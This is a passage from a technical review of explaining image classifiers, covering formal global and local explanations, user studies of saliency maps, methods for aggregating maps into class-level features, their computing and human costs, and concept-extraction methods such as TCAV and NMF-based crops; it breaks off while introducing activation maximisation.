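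The example illustrates the calculation, but no actual classifier could have these three sets as its complete list of contrastive reasons. {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} meet all three sets just as well, and Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimal global sufficient reason is unique. For example, the zebra image with all three features loses its label if the mane and the grass are both removed. If the mane is removed first, the label survives until the grass is removed too, so grass is a contrastive reason by itself for the image without the mane. The same can be done with any contrastive reason, so each one contains a feature that is a contrastive reason by itself for some image. A hitting set must include all of these single features, and together they meet every larger set too, so there is exactly one smallest hitting set.

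The smallest global sufficient reason consists of all the features that are locally necessary for at least one input. For the first classifier, these are stripes, mane and grass. It thus identifies every feature the classifier uses on at least one input, rather than what the class requires.

The other half of the theorem is more useful for that purpose. A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can be altered to change the label of any input, and a smallest one is a smallest set that shares a feature with every local sufficient reason. For the inputs labelled "zebra", the minimal sufficient reasons are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, grass}, so the smallest set that shares a feature with both is {stripes}.

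The restricted version also shows how much one image contributes. With only the stripes-and-mane image, the list contains one minimal reason, {stripes, mane}, and either feature would meet it, so the candidates narrow from three to two. Adding the stripes-and-grass image eliminates the mane. Two images are enough to leave one candidate in a classifier this small, but we would need to know all the zebra inputs to be sure that no other image would eliminate stripes too.

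### What it costs to answer for every input

Checking every input is impractical even with the whole network available. Twenty binary features already allow more than a million inputs. Bassan and colleagues asked whether a faster method could exist, and classified each question by its computational complexity, or how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. Their results for neural networks are for fully connected networks with ReLU units.

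| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is this feature necessary? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| What share of the ways to fill in the other features keeps the label? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

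"Polynomial time" means that the work grows at a manageable rate as the input gets larger. No known method answers coNP-complete questions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though a single counterexample is enough to prove that the answer is no. Researchers believe that $\Sigma_2^P$ and $\Pi_2^P$ questions are harder, and that #P questions, which involve counting, are harder than those.

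Testing whether a feature is necessary for one input takes two runs of the network, one with the feature as it is and one with it flipped. Deciding whether it is necessary for every input is coNP-complete. A single input can show that the feature is not always necessary, and anyone can check that input with the same two runs, but there may be no comparably short proof that it is always necessary. The two-run test depends on features having a limited number of values. Bassan and colleagues note that deciding necessity for one input becomes NP-complete when features can vary continuously.

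The third row shows, surprisingly, that finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder for one input than for all inputs at once. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, and an algorithm may have to search among them for the smallest. There is only one minimal sufficient reason for all inputs. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the features, going through them in any order, and dropping each one if those remaining are still sufficient. This takes one check per feature. Each check is coNP-complete, but neural network verification software can attempt it.

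Redundancy follows the same pattern but necessity follows the opposite one, so neither local nor global explanation is easier in general. The results describe the worst case, so they do not predict how long it would take to explain a particular network.

The easier global problem can also have a less useful answer. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, a follow-up, concede that the conditions are extremely strict and that the result often includes nearly every input feature. They replace the guarantee with an average. For a set $S$, draw an input $x$ at random, then draw another input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$, and ask how often the two get the same label:

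$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\Pr_{z}\left(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right)\right]$$

A set $S$ counts as sufficient if $v(S)$ reaches a chosen threshold $\delta$. With the eight inputs of the first classifier equally likely, $v$ for stripes alone is the average of two cases. When stripes are absent, the label is always "not zebra", so two random inputs always agree. When stripes are present, three inputs in four are zebras, so two random inputs agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. The average is 0.8125. The mane alone reaches only 0.5625, as does grass. Stripes would therefore be the only single feature to pass a threshold of 0.8.

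This average is more informative than a list of all three features, but it allows exceptions, so it cannot show that a class requires a feature. It also depends on how often each input occurs. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, the follow-up proves that an algorithm can find a global set with no superfluous features in polynomial time, whereas the corresponding task for one input is NP-hard. The algorithm is efficient because its result only has to hold for images in the dataset.

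### Features instead of positions

In all of these definitions, a feature means the same thing in every input. For example, the first feature of the three-feature classifier is always stripes. But a network receives pixels, and what a given pixel shows changes from image to image. The pixel in row 60, column 90 may be on the zebra's neck in the waterhole photograph and in the sky in the next one.

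A requirement stated over pixel positions would carry very little information. Zebras can stand anywhere in the frame, so probably no single position matters in every zebra image. But almost every position probably matters in some image, so a global sufficient reason made of pixels could easily be the entire grid. We would learn nothing about stripes from either result, so the requirement has to be stated over features that can be recognised wherever they appear.

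Removing the stripes from an image can test whether the network needed them to assign its label, but someone must decide what counts as stripes and how to remove them. Covering the animal's neck with a grey square also hides its outline. Repainting the neck brown keeps the outline but adds a patch of colour that may not have appeared in the training images. If the label then changes, the cause may be either the missing stripes or the added colour. Showing that stripes were necessary even for this one image therefore requires removing them without changing anything else.

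Refuting a claim about what a class requires is less secure in practice than in logic. An image without stripes that the network labels "zebra" refutes the claim that the class requires stripes only if the stripes are really gone. Faint traces that a person overlooks could still raise the zebra score. The network may also rely on a property that does not match the human word, such as alternating light and dark bands of a certain width. An animal with unusually broad stripes might then lose the label, and a striped deckchair might raise the score, without either image revealing much about "stripes" as people understand them.

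The definitions also allow every combination of features, including those that no photograph shows. If every available photograph of a zebra shows a mane, an image that would refute the mane requirement has to be edited or synthesised. Someone studying how the network behaves on safari photographs could reasonably exclude such an image, but someone studying what the class score depends on could not. A requirement is relative to a set of inputs, so any statement of the requirement should specify that set.

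### Whether maps help people predict new outputs

A person who studies maps for a dozen images might still learn enough about the class to predict the network's output for another image, even without being able to prove that the class requires a particular feature. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this on 64 participants with technical backgrounds but not necessarily expertise in machine learning.

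The network was a version of VGG-16 trained to detect 20 kinds of object in photographs. Each participant saw 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven. To help them, each photograph came with 12 similar training images and the network's results for those. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of the 12 images, missed it in three, and detected it in three where it was absent.

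Half of the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example. Nobody saw a map for the photograph whose result they had to predict, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether explanations of some images carry over to another. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the classification scores, and paid a bonus of 50 pence for each correct answer.

Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference narrowly reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Seeing the scores had no significant effect. The maps did not make participants more confident.

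Most of the participants' correct predictions were for photographs in which the network had succeeded. Across all the groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the participants who saw maps. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors. Participants may have been judging whether they could recognise the animal themselves.

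Participants who saw the maps mentioned the legs, outline, tail and belly of horses more often, while those who did not were more likely to mention the background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing a feature was not enough. In a new photograph, the feature may appear at another size or angle. A map also does not show how far the score would fall if the feature were missing, or whether that depends on what else is present. In the three-feature classifier, for example, removing the mane is decisive in one image and harmless in another.

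Maps were especially uninformative when the network had missed an animal. They usually highlighted very little, and participants could not tell which feature would have led to a detection. Maps also cannot easily mark contrast or lighting, which are properties of the whole image.

Alqaraawi and colleagues concluded that instance-based explanations alone cannot give a solid understanding of how a network classifies images. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion. It used two classes, one network and one kind of map, and a different method might have helped more. The photographs all had mid-range scores, because those with scores near the threshold had been almost unpredictable in pilot studies. The experiment included no photographs in which the network had correctly detected nothing, and the order of the tasks was not fully balanced.

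Inaccurate maps could explain the poor results. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed that uncertainty by simulating the classifier. They used curves instead of images so that participants could not rely on recognising an object. A curve's class depended on whether it contained a peak or a valley, which was placed at random among other bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of each curve. In the most accurate condition, the highlighting overlapped completely with the peak or valley, and in the other three it was shifted to overlap by 85%, 70% or 55%.

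The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Overlap of the heatmap | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

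Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The average for fully correct heatmaps combines two groups, one that predicted well and one that stayed close to guessing. Of the 51 participants in that condition, 31 described a wrong rule. Wrong answers in the study included general trends in the curve and the location of the highlighted region, although that location was random and unrelated to the class.

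Accurate explanations did help some people in this study, so poor maps may have been part of the problem for Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants. But accuracy was not enough for most people to discover a very simple rule, even after 20 examples with feedback. The task was also easier in one respect, because a heatmap accompanied every test curve. However, participants spent a median of only about 12 minutes on the whole study, and longer training might have produced better results. Curves and an invented classifier also differ considerably from photographs and a trained network.

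The image studies that Baer and colleagues review have mixed results. In one, by Colin and colleagues, participants learned from saliency maps and then predicted outputs for new images. A method's score on automated measures of correctness had no clear relation to how well people predicted, and on some datasets the relation was negative. However, the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so correctness might not explain these results.

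*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which concerns language models, distinguishes two kinds of prediction task. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output from an input and its explanation, as Baer and colleagues' participants did. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and its explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to testing what a class requires, since the alteration could be removing the stripes. Alqaraawi and colleagues' task fits neither description exactly, because participants had explanations only for other images.

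Asking people whether they understand a map is a poor substitute for either task. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated 60 pairs of images and maps, partly on whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. Baer and colleagues collected similar ratings alongside their prediction test and found them related to accuracy only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct.

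## Recovering class features from many images, and what it costs

Since one photograph cannot establish what a class requires, the obvious remedy is to explain many photographs and look for what the explanations have in common. For the class "zebra", this takes five steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of images and keep those that it labels "zebra".
2. Make a saliency map of the zebra score for each of them.
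3. Translate each map from pixel positions into terms that apply to every image, such as "neck", "mane" or "grass".
4. Combine the translated maps, for example by averaging.
5. Inspect the result, and return to individual images where it is puzzling.

Step 1 selects images by the label the network assigns, even when it is wrong. A horse misclassified as a zebra is evidence about the zebra class as the network has learned it. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, select images this way and warn that excluding misclassified images may omit information needed to understand the network's failures.

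### Why averaging pixel maps fails

Averaging the maps pixel by pixel in software would be much simpler than step 3, but it can erase a feature that every map locates correctly. Suppose four images are each four pixels wide, and the edge of a stripe appears in a different pixel of each. The correct maps are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their average is ¼ everywhere, which gives no information about the edge.

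Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, measured how much this matters. AGOP stands for "average gradient outer product", a matrix that summarises a network's gradients over its training set. Katakam used only the diagonal, which holds one number for each input value $j$:

$$\text{diag}(M)_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial f(x^{(s)})}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $f$ is the score of the class that the network predicts for image $x^{(s)}$. The algorithm takes one extra backward pass per image during training, squares each gradient entry and keeps a running average. This produces a single map for the whole training set, which software can then read from disk without further computation.

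The main test used 8-by-8-pixel images, each containing a four-pixel shape that determined the class. Katakam scored each map by taking the area shared by its brightest pixels and the shape, then dividing it by the total area the two covered, so a perfect map would score 1. The comparison included Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over 50 steps between a black image and the actual one. A further test used rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects.

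| Test | Averaged map | Integrated Gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in a fixed place, added to the background | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Shape in a fixed place, multiplied with the background | 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape in a random place and orientation | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.061 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.149 | 0.109 | 0.130 |

Averaging helped when the shape stayed in a fixed place, because the noise in individual gradients cancelled out. When the shape moved, the averaged map was barely better than a random one, while Integrated Gradients, applied to one image at a time, did well. Photographs of animals resemble the third test much more than the first two. On the rendered scenes, the averaged map's score of 0.149 was only slightly better than the random score of 0.130, and its brightest pixel never fell on a relevant object, though Katakam presents these scenes as confirmation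 that the method generalises. The average also pools every class in the training set, so it could not serve as a map for "zebra" even if zebras always stood in the same place. Katakam leaves single-class versions to future work.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, an older approach that groups the maps instead of averaging them. An algorithm clusters similar maps, and a person then inspects the clusters for common patterns (Hinns and Martens, 2025, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*). Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that classifiers could use a watermark that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a widely used dataset. Averaging the maps for all the horse photographs might have hidden the watermark's role.

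Hinns and Martens object that position dominates the clustering. If the same watermark appeared in different corners, the method would probably return several clusters, and the viewer would have to notice that they had the same cause. This is a fair criticism, though recognising one watermark in four clusters is still far less work than examining hundreds of separate maps.

Clustering the images instead of the maps avoids the problem of position. Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking “Baby”*, average each channel of the last convolutional layer over the image, which discards most of the information about location. They then cluster the images of one class by these averages. To compare two clusters, they arrange four images from them in a two-by-two mosaic, make a Grad-CAM map of the mosaic, and calculate each cluster's share of the attribution. They average the shares over 25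 mosaics, and an average of 0.5 means that the two clusters receive equal attribution. Clusters with low shares tended to have far fewer counterparts in the training set. Ten clusters form 45 pairs, so the comparison takes 1,125 maps however many images the class contains. The method ranks kinds of image, but a person still has to work out which visible property sets a cluster apart.

### Giving the maps a common vocabulary

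Hinns and Martens translate maps into words with a segmentation model, a separate network that outlines named parts of a photograph. For each segment $R$, they take the average attribution per pixel:

$$\text{attribution}(R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} A_p$$

Here $A_p$ is the value of the saliency map at pixel $p$, and $|R|$ is the number of pixels in the segment. They ignore the sign of the result and rank the segments within each image. The output is a "segment attribution table" with one row per segment. Tables from different images can be combined because a label such as "mane" means the same thing in all of them.

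Dividing total attribution by area favours small parts. An eye that covers 4 pixels with a total attribution of 8 averages 2 per pixel. A coat that covers 100 pixels with a total of 50 averages only 0.5, although it contributes much more overall. The tables also record total attribution, so a reader can check for this, but the published rankings use the average.

Hinns and Martens offer two ways to average a segment's attribution when some images lack that segment. Relative aggregation averages only over the images that contain the segment, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing segment as zero. Suppose that a watermark appears in 15 of 100 images with an average attribution of 6, and a mane appears in all 100 with an average of 2. The watermark ranks higher under relative aggregation, at 6 to 2, but lower under absolute aggregation, at 0.9 to 2. Relative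 aggregation is better for finding a rare shortcut, and absolute aggregation is better for describing a typical image.

Hinns and Martens applied the method to VGG-16 with 100 images for each of three classes: Chihuahua, fire truck and zebra. ChatGPT suggested twelve parts for each class, and the researchers edited the lists so that the segmentation model could find every part. For Chihuahuas, the most important segments were all parts of the face, and the eyes ranked first. The researchers had removed mislabelled or ambiguous photographs, so the result describes how the network treats clear pictures of the class. Six saliency methods largely agreed on the ranking, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading. Absolute aggregation ranks undetected segments last, so some of the agreement only reflects how often the segmentation model found each part.

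A second experiment tested whether the tables could expose a shortcut. Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training images. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15% of the zebra images had it. Accuracy on marked and unmarked test images remained similar until the share passed 25%, so someone checking only accuracy would have noticed the problem later. At the extreme, the network called every marked image a zebra and every unmarked one a horse.

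This is good evidence that aggregated maps can reveal a class-level feature that accuracy does not show. However, the experiment was easier than a real search because the researchers replaced "neck" with "watermark" on the list of twelve segments and computed the tables on test images that all had watermarks. Someone who did not suspect a watermark might not have had the segmentation model look for one, and the watermark's attribution would then have gone to the background or to no segment.

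*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) describes every image in terms of simple shapes, which avoids having to choose names for each class. Its algorithm divides an image into connected light and dark regions, some nested inside others. It labels each region with one of six geometric types (elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex) and one of eight sizes, measured as a share of the image, so a "small circle" means the same thing in every photograph.

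To calculate how much each shape contributes, the method greys out different combinations of shapes and records the class score. A shape's attribution is its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that gives the average change in the score when the shape is added, over all combinations of the other shapes. With 20 shapes there are more than a million combinations, so the algorithm estimates the values from a sample of up to 1,024.

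For the class-level result, Prabhakaran and colleagues divide each shape's attribution by the total for its image, ignoring signs, and then average the positive shares over the $|D_c|$ images of class $c$:

$$G_c^{+}(g,s) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[g_i=g,\, s_i=s]\,\max\left(\tilde{\phi}_i^{(x)}, 0\right)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for shapes of type $g$ and size $s$ and 0 for all others, and $\tilde{\phi}$ is the share. For example, if the small circles in two images have shares of 0.75 and 0.5, the class value for small circles is 0.625. A second formula does the same for negative shares. Keeping positive and negative shares apart is sensible because a shape that raised the score in half the images and lowered it equally in the other half would otherwise average to zero and appear irrelevant.

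The class-level results are less convincing than the formula. In the appendix, rectangles are the main shapes for 46.2% of street signs according to the text, but for 10.0% according to the table, which ranks complex and elongated shapes first. For wall clocks, the figures for rectangles are 34.3% in the text and 26.0% in the table. Fixed rules assigned the shape labels, and in a test on photographs of traffic signs they recovered the true shape only 57% of the time, compared with 74% for a trained classifier. Even with perfect labels, the shape categories are too broad for a class like "zebra", since a stripe and a blade of grass could both count as "elongated". Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture.

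Tabular data needs no translation, because each column has the same meaning in every row. Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, took advantage of this for a classifier that labels network traffic as normal or as an attack, using 18 measurements. The classifier was a set of decision trees, not a neural network. For each training example, a logic solver finds a minimal set of features responsible for the prediction. The class-level explanation is the union of these sets over all the examples assigned to the class:

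$$E_c = \bigcup_{i:\, f(x_i)=c} F_i$$

A clustering step then adds a typical range of values for each feature in the union.

A union of minimal sufficient reasons can include features that the class doesn't require. For the classifier with the score $a(b+c)$, the union over the zebra images lists all three features, while the intersection contains only the required one, stripes. Adding images can enlarge the union but never shrink it, and the reverse holds for the intersection. A union over a thousand images may therefore list nearly every feature, which is the same weakness that a global sufficient reason has.

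Jemaa and colleagues tested their class-level explanations indirectly. They altered test examples until the classifier changed its prediction, then flagged examples whose important features were missing from the class's list or outside the usual range. They flagged 1,731 of 2,821 altered examples (61.4%). They do not report what share of unaltered examples the check would flag, so it is hard to judge how distinctive the class descriptions are.

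| Method | Shared terms | How the explanations are combined | What limits the class-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katakam | Pixel positions | Mean squared gradient | Objects move, and all classes are pooled |
| Hinns and Martens | Named segments | Mean attribution or mean rank | Someone must know which segments to name |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Shape types and sizes | Mean positive and negative shares | Shape labels are often wrong and ignore texture |
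| Jemaa and colleagues | Named columns | Union, with value ranges | Includes features needed only in some cases |

Segment tables seem the most useful of the four for photographs because a reader can understand their terms and check them against the images, but they also depend the most on human judgement.

### Counting the passes and the hours

The computing cost of step 2 is the number of images, $N$, multiplied by the number of passes through the network for each map, $p$:

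$$C = N \times p$$

An ImageNet class has up to about 1,300 training photographs. The totals below count a forward pass and its backward pass as one pass.

| Passes per map | Example | Passes for 1,300 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain gradient | 1,300 |
| 50 | Integrated Gradients | 65,000 |
| 1,024 | MorphoSHAP's sampling limit | about 1.33 million |
| 4,000 | RISE on VGG-16 | 5.2 million |

Step 1 adds one forward pass per image in the collection, including images that turn out to belong to other classes. The ImageNet training set requires about 1.2 million passes, but these sort the images for all 1,000 classes at once.

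Computing the maps for one class takes little time. Prabhakaran and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet photographs, averaging over three networks. Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds per image and Integrated Gradients 1.64 seconds. At those speeds, 1,300 maps for one class would take 26 seconds with Grad-CAM and about 36 minutes with Integrated Gradients. All 1,000 classes would take about 7 hours and 25 days, respectively. The number of passes is only a rough guide to the time, since MorphoSHAP needed 0.13 seconds per image. One reason may be that many images contain few shapes, which limits how many combinations the algorithm can sample (eight shapes have only 256).

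Sampling fewer combinations can also be good enough. When Prabhakaran and colleagues varied the number of sampled combinations from 32 to 4,096, their two measures of accuracy stopped improving at 256. For 1,300 images, using 256 would reduce the limit from 1.33 million passes to about 333,000.

The human work is harder to reduce. In a user study of MorphoSHAP, participants saw a heatmap beside a partly hidden photograph and chose the object from a list. They took a median of 6.78 seconds with MorphoSHAP's heatmaps, the fastest of the four methods. At that pace, a person would need about two and a half hours to look once at 1,300 maps for one class, without taking notes or comparing them. Doing this for 1,000 classes would take about 2,450 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Hinns and Martens consider reviewing maps on this scale infeasible, particularly when the pattern of interest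 affects only a small part of the data.

Aggregation removes most of the viewing but requires labelling. Twelve segments in each of 1,300 photographs make up to 15,600 outlines, which would take a person up to 130 hours to draw at 30 seconds each. A segmentation model can draw them automatically, though it gets some wrong and misses others. People still have to choose the part names, check that the model can find those parts, and decide which photographs are too ambiguous to include.

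### What many images leave uncertain

Suppose that someone edits the stripes out of $n$ zebra images and the network drops the label every time. How common could exceptions still be? If a share $q$ of all zebra images would keep the label without stripes, the probability of seeing no exception in $n$ independent images is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

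$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Images without an exception | Upper limit on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,300 | 0.23% |

A feature found in one image of a class could still be missing from almost any share of the others. If it appears in all 1,300 images of the class, an exception rate above 0.23% can be ruled out, which still allows up to 2,300 exceptions in a million zebra images. To lower the limit to 0.01%, a person would need about 30,000 images. No finite sample can lower it to zero, so none can show that a feature is required, since a required feature has no exceptions.

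The formula also depends on conditions that photographs often don't meet. The images must be independent, and ten pictures of the same animal taken on the same afternoon are not. The limit applies only to images from the same source as those tested, so a test on safari photographs provides little evidence about drawings of zebras. The removals also have to be clean. A saliency map with bright stripes does not count as a successful removal test, because it does not show whether the label would change if the stripes were removed.

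Averaging the maps does not get around this. The three zebra images of the classifier $a(b+c)$ have gradient-times-input maps of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) for stripes, mane and grass. The average is

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Stripes, the required feature, have the highest average attribution, twice that of the mane or the grass. But no particular value separates a required feature from one that is merely common, so a reader could not tell from these averages whether the class requires stripes, all three features or none of them.

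The result also changes with the mix of images. Suppose that 90% of the zebra photographs show stripes and a mane without grass, and the other 10% show stripes and grass without a mane. The average attribution is then (1, 0.9, 0.1) for stripes, mane and grass. The mane now appears almost as important as the stripes, although the classifier is unchanged and does not require a mane. Because the average depends on the photographs as well as the classifier, it is a reasonable way to look for class-level features but does not reliably show which ones the classifier requires.

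Unlike a list of exceptions, the average suggests candidate features. Someone who starts with (1, 0.9, 0.1) can test the stripes and the mane first. A single photograph with grass and no mane is enough to show that the mane is not required.

### Extracting concepts from a sample

Finding the common features of a class takes far fewer images than ruling out exceptions. If a feature matters in 20% of images, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes none of those images is about one in 650,000. If it matters in only 1%, the chance is 55%. A small sample is enough to find what usually raises the score, but it will often miss rare cases. Methods that extract concepts have this limitation.

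TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best known of the early methods. A person supplies images of a concept such as stripes, and the method finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images. It then checks, for each image of a class such as zebra, whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score. ACE, by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), removes the need to supply concepts. It cuts the images of a class into segments, groups similar segments and uses TCAV to score each group. CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues (2023), also extracts concepts automatically and can show where each one appears in an individual image.

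In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) criticised TCAV and ACE for computing gradients for each image separately and then summarising them to get a result for a class. A gradient describes the network only close to one image, and treating the images in isolation ignores what the network has learned about them as a group.

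The objection has some force against gradients, but less against separate explanations in general. If a score reaches its maximum as soon as either a mane or grass is present, then in an image with both, a small change to either one has no effect and both gradients are zero. Averaging the gradients over a thousand such images still gives zero, even though removing both features would sharply lower the score. A masking method that removed the two features together would detect their effect in each image separately.

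Wu and colleagues instead learn one pattern of pixel changes, $\delta$, for the whole class. They subtract the same pattern from all $N$ images and adjust it to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Z(x_i-\delta)_y + Z(t(x_i-\delta))_y\right) + \lambda D(\delta)$$

Here $Z(\cdot)_y$ is the class score, and $D$ measures the size of the pattern, which should be as small as possible. The function $t$ adds noise and a slight rotation so that the pattern does not rely on effects that a trivial change would undo. The importance of an internal unit is the average fall in its activation when the pattern is applied. A unit whose average activation falls from 5 to 1 has an importance of 4, and a unit whose activation rises has an importance of zero. To describe the result in words, the researchers combine the channels according to their importance and measure how well the combination distinguishes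 images of a given concept from unrelated images.

They tested the method on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The patterns reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 87.7% to 9.7%, with similar falls for GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They then trained a small network to recognise each class from the weighted channels alone. For ResNet-50, this network was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 89.0% when the weights came from averaged gradients. The method also ranked concepts better than TCAV. Adding the five most important concepts to a blank image restored over 74% of the original accuracy, and deleting the five most important from real images reduced accuracy by over 45%.

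If deleting the top five concepts caused a reduction close to 45%, about half of the correct predictions survived. For those images, either the network had enough other evidence or the images had never contained all five concepts, so the network did not require all five. Wu and colleagues say they want concepts that are "frequently important" for a class, such as leaves for trees, rather than concepts that are required. They accept that their method gives less weight to unrepresentative images, such as a tree without leaves. If the network still labels such an image "tree", it does not require leaves to recognize a tree.

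The learned pattern is a form of adversarial perturbation, a small change designed to mislead a network, and it need not cover or erase anything a person would recognise. For example, it may weaken a stripe-detecting unit without removing the stripes. The method also doesn't necessarily take less computation than making separate maps. Each adjustment of $\delta$ on the full set requires two passes per image, so 100 adjustments with 1,300 images would take 260,000 passes.

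Herdt and Otero Baguer reduce the computation by using fewer images, at most 60 validation images that the network assigns to the class. For each image, they record the activations at a chosen hidden layer and calculate how much each position in the layer contributed to the class score. They average this attribution over 20 noisy copies of the image to make it more stable. They then set the activations to zero at positions with negative attributions and multiply the other activations by their attributions, so that the most influential positions count the most.

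The next step, non-negative matrix factorisation, reduces all these activations to six features:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each row of $X$ holds the weighted activations at one position of one image. The six rows of $H$ are the features, and $W$ gives the amount of each feature at each position. None of the matrices contains negative numbers. For example, a position with the activations (2, 4, 3) could consist of two units of the feature (1, 2, 0) and one unit of (0, 0, 3). The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, so 60 images give 2,940 rows. The factorisation describes all of these rows as combinations of six features, each a list of 2,048 numbers.

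Readers can't interpret a list of 2,048 numbers, so Herdt and Otero Baguer search all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for the small crop whose activations point most nearly in the same direction. A class explanation consists of six such crops. With 20 noisy copies of each image, the attributions take about 1,200 passes per class for 60 images, compared with 26,000 for 1,300 images. The search adds 50,000 forward passes, but the stored activations can be reused for every class. The reader looks at six crops instead of 1,300 maps.

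To test an explanation, the researchers stacked its six crops into a single image and checked whether the network assigned that image to the class. Crops from images of the class might pass because each one already contains a recognisable piece of the object, so the researchers repeated the test using only crops from images that the network had assigned to other classes.

| Network and layer | Crops from any image | Crops only from images assigned to other classes |
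|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, last convolutional layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |

The percentages are shares of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the stricter test for basketball, the crops came from pictures that the network had labelled as a balloon, a racket, a wooden spoon, a rugby ball and, in two cases, a volleyball. The network classified the combined image as a basketball.

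Passing the stricter test is strong evidence that the six features together can produce the class, but not that the class requires any of them, because the test never removes a feature. One or two of the crops might have been enough. The stacked image is also unlike any photograph, and Herdt and Otero Baguer acknowledge that their procedure could equally be described as a way to generate adversarial examples. The results also depend heavily on the layer. The last layer scores best, but Herdt and Otero Baguer suspect its crops are harder for people to interpret.

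A failed test on the Alaskan malamute, a sled dog, led the researchers to look for features that separate it from the Siberian husky. Given the stacked crops of malamute noses, eyes and ears, the adversarially trained network assigned only a 14% probability to "malamute" and ranked "Eskimo dog" first. The crops for the husky looked almost the same. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of both breeds. Three of the six features for the malamute now showed dog feet on grass, grass alone and the tops of human heads.

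They followed up the last of these by pasting a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had labelled as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 37.7% to 26.5%, and that of "malamute" rose from 20.3% to 26.5%. A black patch of the same shape lowered both probabilities slightly, so covering part of the picture does not explain the rise. The pasted person came from a photograph that the network had labelled as a malamute, and a person from another source would have made a better test. Even so, the experiment suggests that human heads raise the malamute score, a claim that neither the saliency map of one dog nor the original six crops could have supported.

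Real crops have their own limitation, because each contains more than the feature it is meant to illustrate. Herdt and Otero Baguer encountered this with a network that detects tumours in tissue samples. For three features of one skin cancer, the best-matching crops showed islands of tumour cells, so a reader would have concluded that the network responds to the islands. When the researchers synthesised images for the same features, each image showed the edge of an island facing in a particular direction.

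## How an image is synthesised for a class

Activation maximisation avoids the surroundings that come with a real crop, because it starts from noise and anything recognisable in the finished image has appeared during the optimisation. For a class $c$, the goal is the image

$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I}\ \left[S_c(I) - \lambda R(I)\right]$$

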